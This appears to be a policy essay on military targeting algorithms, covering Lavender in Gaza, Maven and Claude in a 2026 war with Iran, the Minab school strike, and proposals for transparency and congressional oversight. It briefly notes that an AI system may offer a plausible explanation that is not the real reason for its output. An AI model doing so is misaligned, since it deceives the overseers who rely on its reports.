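Deeks noted in 2018 that Israel had many artificial intelligence companies and extensive data about the groups and individuals it was fighting. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported, in +972 Magazine and Local Call, that the Israeli army had used a machine-learning system called Lavender to look for members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad in Gaza. If the report is right, Lavender is the closest known match to Deeks's forecast about identifying fighters.

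Abraham relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and that at one stage it marked up to 37,000 people. Staff had checked a sample of several hundred and found that about 90% were correct. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 were wrongly marked.

Even the other 90% may have included people whom the army could not lawfully attack. One source said that the people who trained the system had applied the term "Hamas operative" loosely, including to civil defence workers. This is another example of the labelling problem, because a program that learns from such examples will flag people who resemble civil defence workers as well as those who resemble fighters.

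The officers also described something like automation bias. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking whether the person was a man. Two said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. If so, commanders had replaced case-by-case judgements of proportionality with the kind of fixed number a program would need.

The army denied the central claim, saying that it does not use an artificial intelligence system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described its information systems as tools for analysts, who must independently verify that each target is lawful, and called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The Guardian then reported on a 2023 talk in which an officer from Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence agency, described using machine learning in 2021 to find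 unknown Hamas members by their resemblance to known ones. Like the army, he said that people made the decisions. His talk makes the army's general denial hard to accept, but it does not confirm what the six officers said about scores, error rates and 20-second checks in the later war.

### The war with Iran

The United States used Maven on a much larger scale against Iran in 2026. By then it included Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite, drone, radar and intelligence data and lets staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging. US officials said that the system identified high-priority targets and helped choose weapons for them, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). A Foreign Policy In Focus commentary, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), says that the system supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes, a figure it credits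 to Reuters.

Deeks's forecast focused on armed groups whose members hide among civilians, but this was a war against a state. She also did not foresee large language models. The Decoder says Anthropic's Claude was part of the system and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026), however, says Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Both accounts could be true if officers then turned some of those points into targets.

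A language model is harder to check than the tools Deeks had in mind. Programmers can test a risk score against past cases and measure how often it is wrong. They have no comparable error rate for a model that summarises intelligence files or drafts a list of targets. Crootof points out that such models sometimes make up answers.

The case that has attracted most attention also happened on the war's first day, 28 February, when Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 dead, while Iranian state media put the toll at 182. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base. Air Force Times, citing Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, reports that the school was inside the base's perimeter until a wall was built between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own website.

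The best-supported explanation is that US records still listed the building as military. Orenstein (2026) explains in *When Intelligence Fails* that a preliminary inquiry traced the mistake to the Defense Intelligence Agency's outdated coding of the target. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen, partly because the military's systems did not exchange data. Semafor's sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed people working with old information. Comparing old and new satellite images would have shown the new walls and a separate entrance, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison.

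In September, Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's unpublished investigation. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that officials involved in the investigation listed flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery, staff cuts and too much reliance on artificial intelligence as contributing causes, though its headline goes further than that list. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

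These reports are compatible. If a database lists a school as a naval facility, software that draws on it may recommend the school as a target, and hurried staff may assume that someone has checked. On this reading, people made the original error years earlier, and the software may have repeated it and made it look more reliable. The investigation has not been published, so whether Maven did this remains unproven.

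Staff may even have had a warning. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Staff were also busy, as Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* says that hundreds of new locations had reportedly been added to lists of potential targets in the weeks before the attack.

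### Would better tools mean fewer mistakes?

Crootof blames the Pentagon's process for choosing targets, whether or not the Pentagon used artificial intelligence at Minab. She cites research on more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. Tools that reduced misidentification could save many lives. The Biden administration hired about 166 people to help prevent civilian harm and told the military to use artificial intelligence for that purpose too. The Trump administration abolished the posts. Palantir calls the technology in its product Maven "critical" to protecting civilians in war.

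The anthropologist Lucy Suchman disagrees, arguing in *Algorithmic warfare and the reinvention of accuracy* (2020) that military enthusiasts confuse hitting a chosen point accurately with knowing who is there. She thinks automated analysis makes targeting less discriminating because it turns doubtful profiles of people into many apparently precise targets.

Suchman's argument is strongest where software classifies people. An analyst can compare photographs to see whether a building has a new wall, and a program that does this faster could have helped at Minab. But whether a man is a fighter depends on what he does and why, and if a program is trained on mislabeled examples, more computing power will not correct them. Her argument is weaker against tools that look for signs of civilians, or that block a strike until somebody has reviewed an old file.

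A military also has to choose whether to use the time that software saves to check each target more carefully or to attack more targets. Crootof herself warns that artificial intelligence increases the number of targets an operator can engage. If a tool halved the rate of mistakes but the military used it to carry out three times as many strikes, the military would still kill more civilians.

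## Who can check such predictions, and would more openness help?

The public still does not know whether Maven helped put the Minab school on a target list, because the Pentagon has not published its investigation. Deeks expected this kind of problem when she warned of a "double black box", an opaque algorithm inside an already secret operation.

### What outsiders cannot see

Deeks lists four things that someone checking a prediction may be unable to find out. The most basic is whether anyone used an algorithm at all. Police in New Orleans used prediction software from the data company Palantir without telling the public, so questions about how it worked and whether it was biased went unanswered.

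Someone who knows about an algorithm may still not know what data it learned from, and so can't tell whether its examples of "fighters" were confirmed cases or analysts' guesses. Companies also often withhold the code as a trade secret. Publishing it would help less than one might expect, because few people can read code and a machine-learning program learns its rule for deciding cases from data rather than having programmers write it.

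Depending on the model, even a person with the data and the code may be unable to work out how the program weighed the facts. Anyone who has the weights of a logistic regression, the formula in the earlier bail example, can recompute a score on a calculator, but a neural network may combine millions of weights in ways that nobody can follow.

Officials could end most of this secrecy by announcing that they use an algorithm, describing its data and giving the code to an independent examiner. They could not simply decide to make a complex model intelligible, but they could choose a simpler one and accept some loss of accuracy. Based on the results of the New York bail study, a court that required logistic regression would have given up about a fifth of the possible improvement.

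In 2018 Deeks saw reason to be optimistic that the military would insist on explainable models, but she sounded more doubtful on the Lawfare podcast in July 2025. She said that, as she understood it, making a system easier to explain tends to make it less effective, and that a system may give a plausible explanation that is not the real reason for its output. Her host, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, replied that people do this too. Deeks answered that Congress can at least summon the treasury secretary and keep asking questions if the first answers are unconvincing.

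### Why courts and Congress are weak checks

Even a criminal defendant, who has far more rights than a wartime detainee, may be unable to check how a risk score was calculated. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a COMPAS report that rated him as high risk. The manufacturer treated the formula as a trade secret, and Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process.

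In *Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis, reasoning that he could check his own answers and the criminal record behind the score. He still could not check the formula. The court required future reports to carry warnings about the tool's limits. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, although the federal government had conceded in a brief that the lack of transparency could "raise serious issues".

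Loomis at least knew the score existed, and he had a lawyer and a court of appeal. A civilian interned under the Fourth Geneva Convention can appeal, but Deeks points out that the convention does not expressly oblige the state to show him its evidence that he is a threat. In a non-international armed conflict, a detainee may have nowhere to appeal.

Several doctrines can end a case in an American court before a judge considers whether the government acted lawfully. To have standing, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury of their own. Under the political question doctrine, judges leave some matters to the president and Congress. The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence that would harm national security if it came out.

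In 2010 a federal court cited standing and the political question doctrine when it dismissed a father's suit to stop the government from killing his son, the American cleric Anwar al-Awlaki, in Yemen. Other courts relied on the state secrets privilege to dismiss suits by men who said the CIA had secretly moved them abroad and mistreated them. A secret algorithm would make standing even harder to establish, because a plaintiff who doesn't know about a program can hardly show that it harmed him.

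Congress can demand information, but the executive controls most of it. The law requires the executive to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", yet Senator Ron Wyden said in 2012 that he had repeatedly learned of serious government wrongdoing only from the press. Oversight sometimes works, as when the Supreme Court ruled against the Bush administration in several Guantanamo cases. But Deeks thinks the country has come to rely on leaks, disputes between agencies and pressure from allies. These are poor ways to catch an algorithm's mistakes, because officials can only leak errors that someone has noticed.

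### Who answers for an error?

When someone finds an error, it may be unclear whom to blame. Deeks mentions the engineer who wrote the program, the members of the armed forces who compiled its data and the senior officials who authorised its use. The commander who ordered the attack might also be to blame. She does not choose among them, but she wants the military to trace each error to its source so that it can at least improve the algorithm, even if nobody is punished.

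For proportionality, the usual test of a commander's decision is what a "reasonable military commander" would have done in the same situation. This test can work for decisions based on algorithms if commanders know how reliable their tools are. In the earlier invented example of a city with 5,000 fighters, only 29% of the people the tool flagged were fighters. A commander who knew this and attacked because of a flag alone could hardly call his decision reasonable. One who had heard only that the tool finds 80% of fighters might have trusted it in good faith, so much depends on what the testers told him. Deeks wants officers to treat a prediction as one piece of intelligence among others, and to weigh it by the tool's past accuracy and how well the prediction fits the other intelligence.

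Criminal guilt is harder to establish. A person generally commits a war crime only if he acts with intent and knowledge. An analyst who leaves a file out of date, a programmer who imports it and a commander who trusts the result may all be careless without any of them knowing that the target is a school. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness, but not ordinary negligence, as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. That standard could cover a commander who ignored an obvious warning. A state can owe reparation for its forces' violations even when no individual is guilty, but victims would still need evidence of what went wrong.

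### The case for strategic transparency

Deeks's remedy comes from American experience after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government secretly moved prisoners between countries, held some at CIA sites that the Red Cross could not visit, and used harsh interrogation methods. It sent hundreds of others to Guantanamo, expecting that they could not challenge their detention in court. Journalists, lawsuits and hobbyists who tracked small aircraft exposed much of this. Deeks argues that the secrecy made the backlash worse, damaging the country's reputation and its cooperation with allies.

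Officials later began to explain the rules without revealing where they would strike next. In 2006 the State Department's legal adviser, John Bellinger, defended the government's legal position before a European audience, and Obama's officials gave similar speeches. In 2012 the Defense Department published Directive 3000.09, which requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In 2013 the White House released its policy on killing terrorism suspects away from active battlefields, which required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt. A 66-page report in 2016 set out the legal basis for American operations in six theatres of conflict.

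Deeks wants the military to treat predictive algorithms in the same way. It would publish:

- why it uses them, what they cost and what it gains;
- how it will comply with international law, whether by coding legal limits into the software or by having people apply the law separately;
- how it will test its data, avoid training on biased examples and teach users to resist automation bias.

The contents of the algorithms, the detailed data, the individual predictions and the operations could stay secret.

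Deeks expects more openness to improve decisions, because the State and Justice Departments, allies and outside computer scientists could spot problems early. By stating its legal views, the United States could encourage other countries to state theirs and so influence the law, as it has tried to do for cyber operations. Congress and campaign groups might object less, and courts might defer more to a government with clear, regular procedures. The military would welcome that deference, but it is an odd advantage to claim for a reform meant to improve accountability, since judges who defer more will look less closely.

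The historical evidence for these benefits is thin. To show that disclosure reduced criticism, Deeks cites an article that found the Obama administration faced little criticism of its legal and ethical record for most of its first term, but the 2013 policy and the 2016 report both came after that term. The government had also closed the CIA's secret sites and banned harsh interrogation by then, which may have done more to satisfy critics than any explanation.

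One of Deeks's examples also shows the limits of publishing only summary figures. In 2016 the director of national intelligence announced that 473 strikes outside active war zones between 2009 and 2015 had killed between 64 and 116 non-combatants. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 380. The government gave no breakdown by strike, so outsiders could not tell which strikes the two counts disagreed on. In 2019 President Trump revoked the order to publish these figures.

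### Explaining the rules or limiting the use

Deeks concedes that with algorithms, too, outsiders may be unable to check whether the military has avoided biased data or used enough good data, and that only the military, and perhaps members of the National Security Council, could judge. In her Jotwell review, Eichensehr therefore calls strategic transparency achievable but "likely still insufficient". She thinks it may help with oversight but cannot fix missing or biased data.

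The military could probably publish more than Deeks asks without helping an enemy. Announcing that 29% of a tool's flags had proved correct would not teach anyone how to avoid being flagged, but listing the facts behind each flag might. To publish an accurate error rate, however, the military would first have to find out how often the flags were wrong.

The human rights lawyer Lorna McGregor, replying to Deeks on the ICRC's blog in 2019, wants safeguards in place before a military uses an algorithm. She argues that human rights law applies in war alongside the law of armed conflict, and that militaries should assess a tool's effect on people's rights during its design. They should not use the tool, she argues, without an adequate system for detecting and stopping harm. In her view, letting an algorithm alone decide whom to detain would violate human rights law, because correlations across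 a group cannot produce an individual decision.

McGregor would not be satisfied with adding a human to the process unless that person could understand the algorithm and was prepared to disagree with it. An official may fear being blamed if he releases someone the program rated as dangerous and that person then attacks. Someone has suggested that soldiers, who are used to risk, would defer to an algorithm less than civilian judges do, but Deeks guesses that they would defer more. McGregor wants militaries to monitor and test how much soldiers defer.

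Her proposal demands more than Deeks's, because a military could explain its rules in full and still have to give up the tool. The United States would probably dispute part of her legal premise, since it has long denied that the main treaty on civil and political rights binds it outside its territory. But it could adopt her impact assessments as policy without settling that dispute.

### Deeks turns to Congress

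In 2018, Deeks relied mainly on the military's willingness to explain itself. Her 2025 book, *The Double Black Box*, gives Congress a much larger role. *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) describes her proposal for a framework statute that would restrict high-risk uses of AI in national security and keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The executive would report to Congress on AI much as it already does on covert action. It would also have to notify Congress of certain decisions, a requirement modeled on the War Powers Resolution, which gives a president 48 hours to report sending forces into hostilities. Congress would set up a joint committee on AI to receive this information.

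On the podcast, Deeks defined high-risk tools mainly as those that can kill people or lead to their detention, so the statute would cover both uses that most concerned her in 2018. She said she focuses on whether the government acts lawfully, effectively and accountably because people who disagree about what it should do may still agree on how it should do it.

Patel, who co-directs the national security programme at the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, thinks these models fit AI badly. Covert operations and troop deployments are distinct events that can be reported, but software that supports a battlefield headquarters may run continuously, so Congress would have to decide which of its many outputs to hear about. Patel also asks whether members and their staff have the expertise to evaluate what they receive. She warns that the public explanations Deeks still wants could turn into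 boilerplate, and she is "not optimistic" that secretive agencies would offer more.

She thinks the government could release more about AI than people assume, since it already publishes redacted opinions of the court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance. She proposed publishing summaries of the annual lists of high-impact AI systems that President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum required agencies to compile. She also wished Deeks had assessed the executive's existing rules. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, for example, still requires "appropriate" human judgement but does not define what is appropriate or who decides.

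Deeks also considers technology companies a possible check on the government, while Patel doubts that firms eager for military business will restrain their customer. A dispute in early 2026 partly supports Patel's doubt. According to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026), Anthropic asked the Pentagon to promise not to use its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans. The Pentagon refused and designated the company a "supply chain risk", a decision that Anthropic challenged. Judging by the headline of Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the dispute did help to bring similar limits before the Senate.

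### What the government did in 2025 and 2026

Congress took a small step towards Deeks's reporting system in its defence act for fiscal year 2026. One section, reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires the defence secretary to notify Congress of waivers under the directive on autonomous weapons. Another creates a Pentagon team to write mandatory rules for assessing and overseeing AI models, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*.

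On 5 June 2026 President Trump rescinded the October 2024 memorandum, on which Patel had hoped to build, and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Agencies could already waive the old memorandum's safeguards if these got in the way of critical operations. The new one directs agencies to adopt AI faster and eliminate "unnecessary barriers". It also calls for testing, compliance with the law and a new governance policy with reporting requirements, and adds a classified annex. The passage that holds commanders and agency heads accountable covers free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and the rights of Americans, but does not mention foreign civilians in a war zone. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accused the administration of paying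 "lip service" to civil liberties.

Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline. The January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. Deeks holds up the directive as a model of openness, but it was not written for the algorithms she had in mind, which recommend targets or detentions and leave the decision to people.

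On 12 June, three and a half months after the Minab strike, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risk that a hurried update would cut testing or limit commanders' use of their own judgement. Senator Gallego's office (2026) said he wanted answers within two weeks on matters including friendly fire, the safety of civilians in countries that host American forces, and whether the Pentagon had briefed its allies. At a Washington hearing in September, critics warned that AI could pick targets faster than people could verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, set out what lawmakers should ask the Pentagon about AI targeting and its protections for civilians.

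The most detailed proposals are in the drafts of the defence act for fiscal year 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version in June by 18 votes to 9. Under the draft, as described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the military would have to:

- let human operators supervise the systems and stop them;
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target;
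- test the systems in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt;
- log failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in a central repository.

Senator Mark Kelly voted against the bill, although his amendment is part of this framework. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that he objected to the bill's cost and to the administration's lack of transparency.

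The records could matter more than anything Deeks proposed in 2018. An investigator with a security clearance could use them to trace a mistaken strike to an old file, a bad prediction or a hasty approval, without the military having to publish anything. The records would be less useful for a language model if they preserved only the model's own explanation of its output.

The House committee's draft is weaker on human control, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, but it addresses the gap in Directive 3000.09. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports in *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that the draft would make the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning and target selection. Combining the two drafts would bring the targeting algorithms Deeks discusses under rules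 with some force. The Senate draft would put the Pentagon's independent testing office in charge of checking that the systems work, so much would depend on that office. The Brennan Center reported in March that the Pentagon had halved the office's staff, and the Arms Control Association says that this year's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.
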